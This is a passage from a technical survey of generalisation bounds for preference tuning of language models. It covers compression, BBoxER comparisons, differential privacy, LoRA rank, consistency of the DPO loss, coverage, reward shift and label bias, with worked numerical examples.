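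*VRM* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound, without compressing weights, on the share of pairs that a reward model ranks incorrectly. The reward model infers hidden variables, such as how much each criterion matters, and the bound's penalty depends on how far their distribution moves from one chosen in advance. The paper argues that a large enough training set makes this penalty small, but this result about the limit does not guarantee a small penalty for a given dataset.

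*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) keeps the model's weights fixed and bounds the error of an optimised prompt. If the prior treats every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 as equally likely, each token takes about 17 bits to encode, so a 100-token prompt needs nearly 60,000 examples to guarantee a generalisation gap of at most 0.1. The paper obtains non-vacuous bounds with less data by using a more informative prior over prompts.

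### Comparisons on the whole dataset

Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, limit how much information from the data can reach the model during training. Their method, BBoxER, uses an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm randomly changes some of the weights, and the developer compares the changed model with the best one so far on the whole dataset. The algorithm's only feedback is which model did better, and it uses this to choose the next change.

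If we fix the random seed, the final model depends on the data only through the answers to these comparisons. After b comparisons with two possible answers each, there are at most 2^b possible final models. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that any one of them has a gap of ε or more, in either direction, to 2e^(−2nε²). Adding up these probabilities gives

P( |gap| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2^(b+1) · e^(−2nε²).

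For this to be at most δ, the number of comparisons must satisfy

b ≤ (2nε² + ln δ)/ln 2 − 1.

GSM8K, a dataset of primary-school maths problems, has 7,473 training examples. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 2nε² is 149.5 and ln δ is −3.0, so the limit is (146.5/0.693) − 1, or 210 comparisons. With 60,000 preference pairs, the limit would be about 1,725 comparisons. This is again the compression bound with one bit per comparison, and it doesn't depend on how many weights the algorithm changes. Some evolutionary algorithms rank several candidates at a time, which takes more than one bit per step and lowers the limit.

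Labiad and colleagues changed all the normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values and are small, in three models. The table shows GSM8K test accuracy, averaged over five runs for the tuned models.

| Model | Before | After 150 comparisons | After 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.3% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 80.0% | 82.9% | 83.6% |

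Even at one bit per comparison, 300 comparisons exceed the limit of 210 bits, so the guaranteed gap grows from 0.10 to 0.12. The largest improvement was in a single run on Llama-3.1-8B's attention layers, which raised accuracy by 7.1 points from 56.9%. That run was also allowed 300 comparisons, but it used half of them for three parallel searches and continued only the best, so by our count its final model depends on about 202 bits, which is within the limit.

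All these improvements are smaller than the ten-point gap that the bound allows, so the bound rules out severe overfitting but cannot show that the tuned model is better than the original on new problems. Each comparison also takes a full pass over the dataset, although it needs much less memory than gradient training.

BBoxER could work with human preferences. Labiad and colleagues suggest A/B tests in which users choose between the responses of two models and the algorithm receives only the overall winner. If users voted honestly and independently, the bound would apply to their rate of approval. The published experiments measure only accuracy on maths and other benchmark questions.

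BBoxER's generalisation bound does not come from stability. A single vote can reverse a close comparison and change the rest of the search. Labiad and colleagues bound the probability that corrupted votes change the final model. If one vote in each comparison is corrupt, their bound is 3b/√(2πn). For b = 210 comparisons on GSM8K, this equals 2.9, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1.

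### Noise that hides each record

*Differential privacy* provides stability by design. A training algorithm is differentially private if replacing one record in its dataset barely changes the probability of any outcome. Formally, for all datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and every set O of possible policies,

P( A(S) ∈ O ) ≤ e^(ε_priv) · P( A(S′) ∈ O ) + δ_priv.

Here ε_priv is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. The developer usually achieves this privacy by clipping each record's gradient and adding random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

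Stability follows in a few lines. The expected value of a loss between 0 and 1 is the integral, over thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. The policies whose loss on z exceeds t form one of the sets O, so the privacy condition applies at every threshold. Integrating it gives

E[ℓ(A(S); z)] ≤ e^(ε_priv) · E[ℓ(A(S′); z)] + δ_priv.

No loss exceeds 1, so the difference between the two expectations is at most e^(ε_priv) − 1 + δ_priv. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) calls this connection folklore, and *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) gives a full proof for δ_priv = 0. In that case, *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020) has a tighter version:

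ε_stab ≤ 1 − e^(−ε_priv).

The loss need not be convex or have a finite smoothness constant. It can even be the 0-1 loss, because the noise makes the policy random.

The stability bound is too weak to be useful when the privacy budget is large. The bound on ε_stab is 0.095 at ε_priv = 0.1, 0.63 at 1 and 0.9997 at 8, a common budget for language models. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) warns that privacy strong enough to give useful stability may be impractical.

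A low training error makes the privacy bound somewhat more useful. Using the privacy inequality in the swapping proof shows that the expected population loss is at most e^(ε_priv) times the expected training loss, plus δ_priv. At ε_priv = 1 and with negligible δ_priv, a training error of 10% guarantees a population error of at most about 27%. If the policy misranks 30% of its training pairs, as it easily might with noisy preference labels, the bound rises to about 82%, which is too high to be useful.

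Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, measured how much privacy reduces accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each private record is a prompt with its reference answer. Because the responses to a prompt affect each other's scores, Zhao and colleagues combined their gradients into one before clipping it and adding noise, so the number of responses does not affect the privacy budget.

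At a privacy budget of 8, the private model kept 85% of the improvement from ordinary GRPO on the MATH benchmark, 90% on GSM8K and 45% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The improvements were modest. On MATH, the private model scored 2.65 points above a control with the same noise but no reward signal, or 1.34 points when the scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Adding enough noise for a budget of 1 lowered MATH accuracy by another 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

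Private training therefore performs acceptably on the maths tasks, but not at privacy levels that imply useful stability. Zhao and colleagues define their privacy budget for adding or removing a prompt, and replacing one doubles it. At their budget of 8, the implied limit on ε_stab is only about one ten-millionth below 1. At a budget of 1, it is still 0.86. The actual run may be much more stable than this, because privacy limits what any possible test can reveal about a record, whereas stability concerns only the average loss.

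Jiang and colleagues make DPO itself private, but they protect only the label recording which response the annotator preferred. This requires much less noise. If g is the gradient of the log-probability ratio of the two responses, the DPO gradient is −βσ(−m)g with the original label and βσ(m)g with the labels swapped. Since σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, the two gradients differ by exactly βg. The label therefore affects the gradient only along g, so their method, PrivDPO, randomises the gradient only in that direction, by randomly rescaling the loss. They trained models with up to 32 billion parameters and report no notable loss of quality.

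Label privacy gives a weaker kind of stability because it limits the effect of swapping a label but not of replacing the prompt and its responses. The swapping proof then applies to new labels on the same pairs, such as those from another annotator, but not to new prompts.

Label privacy does limit memorisation. If a whole run has a label-privacy budget of 1, an observer who sees the tuned policy can guess a coin-flip label correctly at most e/(1 + e), or 73%, of the time. The policy's own ranking is one such guess, so its expected accuracy on coin-flip training labels cannot exceed 73%. The budget adds up over epochs, so two passes with a budget of 1 each raise this limit to 88%.

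### The rank of a LoRA adapter

Capacity bounds for LoRA charge for the rank r, the width shared by the two thin matrices in each adapter.

Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, study a variant that sets one of the two matrices at random and trains only the other. They summarise their bound on the gap as √(r/n), up to logarithmic factors. This leaves out the width and depth of the network. In the full theorem, the main term is

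24 · √( qA / n ),

where q is the number of trainable parameters and A grows with the depth and with the size of the weights. At rank 8, a network with 32 hidden layers of width 4,096 has q ≈ 1.1 million. Even if A were only 1, the term would stay above 1 until n passed 600 million. The theorem also covers plain feed-forward networks and not transformers. Kratsios and colleagues describe the 1/√n rate as optimal, but their lower bound, as stated, shows only that the gap usually exceeds 1/n.

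Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, analyses ordinary LoRA, which trains both matrices, for a single weight matrix of size d × d. The paper bounds the *excess risk*, which is how far the population loss exceeds the lowest achievable value. For the adapter with the lowest training loss, the bound is of order

r · d · log n / n,

and a lower bound of order r · d/n shows that the worst case is nearly this bad. The lower bound can hold in general only if r equals the rank that the task requires, since a developer with a larger adapter could always use part of it. The fast rate also needs the population loss to curve upward around the best adapter. Without this curvature, the bound is of order √(r · d · log n / n).

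With d = 4,096 and 10,000 examples, r · d/n is about 3.3 at rank 8 and 26 at rank 64. With 60,000 examples, it falls to 0.55 at rank 8. These figures leave out the bound's logarithm and a constant that contains the factor 2¹⁵. If every other constant were 1, reducing the bound to 0.1 at rank 8 would take nearly 300 billion examples.

These rates may still help developers choose a rank. Arunan J fine-tuned two small language models on text classification tasks, in 168 runs. In all three combinations of model and task, the validation loss first fell and then rose as the rank increased, as the theory predicts. The rise was statistically significant in two of the three.

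The capacity bounds are loose because they cover every adapter of a given rank, including one that has memorised random labels. The penalty in a compression bound depends only on the compressed size of the update that training found.

### How the methods compare

None of the four methods has yet produced a non-vacuous bound for a human preference objective in the work described here. These methods and held-out testing, which the table includes for comparison, all assume independent examples and, in the forms given above, a bounded loss.

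| Method | Further assumptions | Training it covers | Non-vacuous number for a preference objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes compression | Base model independent of the examples; update fits into few bits | Any procedure | No, but Zhu and colleagues have them for verifiable rewards and Lamb and colleagues for safety judges |
| BBoxER | Base model independent of the examples; data enter only through comparisons | Gradient-free search with a limited number of comparisons | No, only for maths accuracy |
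| Differential privacy | Noise calibrated to a small privacy budget | Any private procedure, including private forms of GRPO | No, because usual budgets are too large |
| LoRA capacity | Bounded weights and a Lipschitz loss; curvature for the faster rate | Any procedure for Kratsios and colleagues; the lowest training loss for Arunan J | No |
| Held-out test set | Test pairs play no part in training or in choosing the policy | Any procedure | Yes, with a few thousand labelled pairs |

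## What does a small generalisation gap leave open?

A developer who could prove that the generalisation gap is close to zero would still know little about the tuned model. A stability bound on the DPO loss limits only the difference between the policy's loss on its training pairs and its loss on new pairs from the same source. Developers usually care more about how often the policy ranks new pairs correctly, how good its generated responses are, and how it behaves on prompts unlike those in its training data.

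The gap is also uninformative without the training loss. A run that barely moves from the reference policy has an excellent stability bound, so a small gap is a good sign only if the training loss is well below its starting value of 0.693.

### From loss to ranking

A pair with a zero or negative reward margin has a DPO loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.693, so a low population loss does limit ranking errors:

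error rate ≤ population loss / 0.693.

The loss gives a useful limit on the error rate only when the loss is very low. In Kruzhilov's HH-RLHF run, the lowest validation loss was 0.634, which guarantees only that the error rate is at most 91%.

The loss can also fall a lot while the policy keeps ranking the same pairs wrongly. Suppose a log-linear policy has a single feature. Half of the pairs compare a polite email with a curt one, and the feature difference (preferred minus rejected) is 1. The other half compare two nearly identical polite emails, and the labellers prefer the one with the slightly lower feature value, so the difference is −0.01. Training that raises the margin on the first half to 3 also lowers the margin on the second half to −0.03. The average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.38, but the policy ranks every pair of near-identical emails wrongly. Each of these mistakes adds only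 0.015 to the loss that a pair would have at a margin of zero, so they hardly affect training.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, build a general result on such near-duplicates. They ask whether a loss close to the lowest that a class of models can reach guarantees a ranking error close to the lowest it can reach. A loss with this property is *consistent* with ranking. They prove that the DPO loss is not consistent for any class of models that meets three conditions:

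- the class includes a model that gives every pair a margin of zero;
- for any single pair, some model in the class ranks it correctly;
- for any ε > 0, however small, there are two responses to which no model in the class can give a margin larger than ε.

One pair is enough to prove this. Suppose the data consist of a single pair that no model in the class can separate by more than ε = 0.01. The lowest possible loss is then at least log(1 + e^(−0.01)) = 0.688. The reference policy has a loss of 0.693, which is within 0.005 of this, but it does not rank the pair correctly, and another model in the class does. As ε shrinks, the difference in loss disappears, but the difference in ranking error stays at 100%. Any formula that bounds excess ranking error in terms of excess loss for every distribution must therefore allow an excess ranking error of 100%, however small the excess loss.

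The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that the loss can be zero while the ranking error is arbitrarily high. The inequality at the start of this subsection shows that this is impossible. The theorem concerns a loss close to the lowest achievable one, which is close to 0.693 for near-duplicates.

The third condition is also debatable for language models. Mohri and Zhong argue that neural networks meet it because they are continuous, which is plausible if the weights are bounded. But a model that can multiply its scores by any factor can make the gap between two responses' scores arbitrarily large once it ranks them correctly. For such models, Mohri and Zhong prove that consistency holds again, provided there are finitely many pairs, the labels do not contradict each other and the model can rank all the pairs correctly.

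They propose a minimum margin as a remedy. If every model in the class had to give every pair a margin of at least w in one direction or the other, and could reach exactly w in both, the excess ranking error would be at most the excess loss divided by w. A continuous network can't meet this requirement if its preference between two responses ever reverses as the prompt varies continuously, because the margin has to pass through zero. They therefore shift the loss to log(1 + e^(w − m)), so that a pair whose margin m equals w still has a loss of 0.693. They interpret IPO, which has a target margin of 1/2, as having a built-in shift.

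The shifted loss does not rescue the guarantee in the hardest case. Its theorem contains an extra term for models that cannot reach the required margin. In the one-pair example with w = 1, this term is 0.99, so the bound is still vacuous. A shift can nevertheless help in practice. Mohri and Zhong scale the required margin with the difference in meaning between the two responses, and compare this method with DPO on UltraFeedback, using Llama-3-8B:

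| Test pairs | DPO | Margin scaled by difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| More distinct half | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| More ambiguous half | 71.6% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 70.0% |

Stability bounds on the ramp loss do cover ranking errors, but they are useful only if most training margins are clearly positive.

### From ranking to writing

A policy can rank responses almost perfectly and still be unable to write a good one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. They used the DPO loss to train a small language model, Pythia-1B, on pairs of one correct cycle and one incorrect ordering of the vertices. The model ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly but generated no correct cycles, even for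 the graphs in its training set.

They also prove that, in general, a policy can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of m even if the total probability of a correct response has grown by at most a factor of e^(m/β). For m = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy writes a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the tuned policy may still need about 45 million attempts to write one.

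The preferred response may even become less probable during training. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculate how a small DPO step on one pair changes its probability. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response, the change is approximately

αβ · σ(−m) · π(y_w | x) · ( ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l ).

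The log-probability of the preferred response falls if the two gradients point in similar directions and g_l, the gradient for the rejected response, is sufficiently longer. The reward margin still rises, because the log-probability of the rejected response falls by more. The probability lost by both responses must go to responses outside the pair.

Jian and colleagues used the question "11 × 12 = ?" to test where DPO moves probability. They sampled 500 answers from a model with half a billion parameters, then used five correct answers as preferred responses and five incorrect ones as rejected responses, leaving out the model's most probable answer. DPO made the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer, which no label favoured.

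### Coverage

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the labelled responses. Suppose a policy halves the probability of every response to a prompt except one strange response, which the reference policy produces once in a million attempts and which appears in no training pair. The reward margins and the DPO loss stay the same, but the policy now produces the strange response half the time. In RLHF, the KL penalty would increase, because it averages over the policy's own responses. The divergence would be about 6.2, which lowers the objective by 0.62 at β = 0.1.

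*Coverage* is the extent to which the data contain the kinds of response that a policy will produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses it to explain the statistical difference between offline methods such as DPO, which train on a fixed dataset, and online RLHF. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) measures it with a coefficient C, the smallest number for which

mean squared reward error on the ideal policy's responses ≤ C · mean squared reward error on the dataset's responses

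for every policy in the class, once each prompt's average error on the dataset's responses has been subtracted. Suppose that one kind of response makes up 1% of the data but 50% of what the ideal policy would write. A policy whose implied reward is off by 1 on these responses and correct on all others has a mean squared error of about 0.01 on the data and 0.5 on the ideal policy's responses, so C is at least about 50.

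*Beyond RLHF* studies a close relative of DPO whose loss has no reference policy, and bounds the KL divergence between the ideal and learned policies by a multiple of C/n, where n is the number of preference pairs. The same guarantee therefore takes fifty times as many pairs when C = 50 as when C = 1. Stability bounds have no such factor because they only cover new pairs from the same source.

### What on-policy data change

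The obvious way to improve coverage is to sample the responses from the current policy. In *on-policy DPO*, the policy generates two responses to each prompt, a labeller compares them, and DPO updates the policy. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. They study log-linear policies under the Bradley–Terry model, with θ no longer than R. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the ideal one. Its responses then resemble those of the ideal policy more closely, which makes the next batch more informative. To bring θ within a distance ε of its ideal value, an offline method needs in the worst case on the order of C/ε² pairs, while on-policy DPO needs on the order of the larger of

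R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε).

With C = 1,000, R = 7, ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the requirement is 100,000 pairs offline and about 5,000 on-policy. The real constants are much larger, so these numbers show only how the requirements scale. Both methods need at least about C pairs to learn anything, because the first batch has to come from the initial policy.

In their experiments, on-policy DPO also performed better than offline DPO on most measures. They tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as the labeller, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses. The length-corrected win rate was 32.0% before tuning, 41.3% after three epochs of offline DPO, and 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three rounds of on-policy DPO. Offline DPO did slightly better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions,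 scoring 57.2% against 55.5% for on-policy DPO.

In on-policy training, replacing one pair in the first round changes the policy, and therefore the responses in every later round. The theorems for a fixed dataset still apply within a single round, where the pairs are independent draws given the previous policy, but not to the whole run.

### When the reward is learned

In RLHF, the policy maximises a learned reward, which may be wrong on the responses the tuned policy generates. Li and colleagues' stability analysis of the second stage of RLHF assumes that the true reward is known and the KL penalty is exact. Tang, Chen and He (2026) drop both assumptions in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, using a PAC-Bayes proof rather than a stability argument.

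Developers usually estimate the KL penalty from the log-ratios log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) of sampled responses, and often clip them to lie between −τ and τ so that a few extreme values do not dominate. Tang and colleagues compare the average learned reward minus this clipped penalty, measured on n prompts with k responses each, with the expected true reward minus the exact penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most the sum of three terms:

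- *Sampling error* comes from the limited number of prompts and responses. It equals (1 + 2βτ) · ( √(D/(2n)) + √(D/(2nk)) ), where D = KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(8/δ). P is a distribution over policies chosen before seeing the data, and Q is the one that training or selection produces. Picking one of M checkpoints that do not depend on the evaluation data makes KL(Q ‖ P) equal to ln M.
- *Reward shift* is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on its own training distribution, multiplied by a coverage coefficient. The coefficient is the root-mean-square ratio between the probabilities of a prompt and response under the tuned policy and under the reward model's data.
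- *Clipping error* is β times the average amount by which the size of the log-ratio exceeds τ.

In an example with β = 0.1, τ = 10, 10,000 prompts with four responses each, and a choice among ten checkpoints, the sampling error is 0.09 at 95% confidence. If one kind of response again makes up 1% of the reward model's data and 50% of the tuned policy's output, the coverage coefficient is 5.0. A reward model that gives these responses a reward of 1 when their true reward is 0, and scores everything else correctly, has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on its training distribution. The reward-shift term is therefore 0.50, which is also how much the model overestimates the tuned policy's average reward. Using more prompts reduces the sampling error but not the reward-shift term.

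Lowering τ reduces the sampling error and increases the clipping error. In this example, their sum is smallest when clipping affects about 6% of the responses.

The coverage coefficient makes the bound hard to use for long responses. If the reward model's data came from the reference policy, the coefficient is at least e^(KL/2), where KL is the tuned policy's divergence from the reference over a whole response. Kruzhilov measured a divergence of 0.54 per token at β = 0.01. At that rate, the divergence over 100 tokens is 54, so the coefficient would be at least 5 · 10¹¹, and the bound would be vacuous unless the reward model was almost perfect. Developers also can't measure the reward model's error directly, because they have preference labels rather than the true reward. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying sources of error than for calculating a guarantee.

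### New wording and new subjects

A policy tuned with DPO can also serve as a reward model, where the *implicit reward* of a response is β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). An *explicit* reward model, as in RLHF, is a separate model with its own output layer. Razin and colleagues trained both from the same language models on the same preference pairs and found that they fail on different kinds of new data.

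In a controlled test by Razin and colleagues, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses were four ways of agreeing and the rejected ones four ways of disagreeing. On new prompts with the same eight responses, both explicit and implicit reward models ranked every pair correctly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, accuracy stayed at 100% for the explicit models but fell to 2% for the implicit ones. The implicit models therefore failed on almost all the paraphrases despite having no measurable gap in accuracy between training prompts and new ones.

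Im and Li's margin equation helps to explain this, because pairs that share no tokens do not influence each other, however similar their meaning. In the same single-token setting, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on unseen tokens, whereas an explicit reward model can succeed if the network represents responses with similar meanings in similar ways. With longer responses, the implicit reward's accuracy can fall below 50%, because raising the probability of one phrase lowers the probability of other phrases that could appear in the same place.

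After training on UltraFeedback, explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on ordinary test pairs and on paraphrased or translated responses, but implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code. The experiments covered six models with one to eight billion parameters.

These are tests of ranking, but Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, evaluated what tuned models write. In one experiment, they tuned models on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. A language model judged each summary against one written by a person. Before DPO, OLMo-3-7B had received supervised training on both kinds of summary.

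| OLMo-3-7B | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 41.5% | 40.4% |
| After DPO on Reddit preferences | 87.8% | 66.9% |

DPO therefore improved the news summaries by 27 percentage points, compared with 46 for the Reddit summaries. Karouzos and colleagues call the difference between the two win rates a generalisation gap, but stability bounds do not limit it, because the prompts come from two distributions. The difference also partly reflects the difficulty of the tasks. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B won 45% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 16% on news articles.

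Training on the new domain reduced the loss of quality. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write news summaries, labelled these as preferred to the original ones, and used the pairs for DPO. OLMo's win rate on news rose to 72.3%. The drawback of these synthetic labels was *mode collapse*, in which the tuned models' responses to the same prompt became much less varied.

### Biases in the labels

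Stability does not protect against a bias that many labels share. Suppose labellers tend to choose the longer response even when it is no better. New pairs from the same labellers have the same bias, so a policy that learns to favour longer responses has a low loss on both training and new pairs, and its generalisation gap can be close to zero. Uniform stability limits the effect of replacing one pair, but if 12,000 pairs share a bias, their combined effect can be up to 12,000 times that limit.

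Random label flips mainly slow learning, but a consistent bias changes what the policy learns, and more data only makes the policy reproduce that bias more accurately. On-policy data do not remove the bias. Kim and colleagues assume that the labeller reports the true preferences, and note that the policy otherwise converges to the labeller's. A held-out test with the same labellers would also miss the bias, so a developer needs judgements from another source to detect it.
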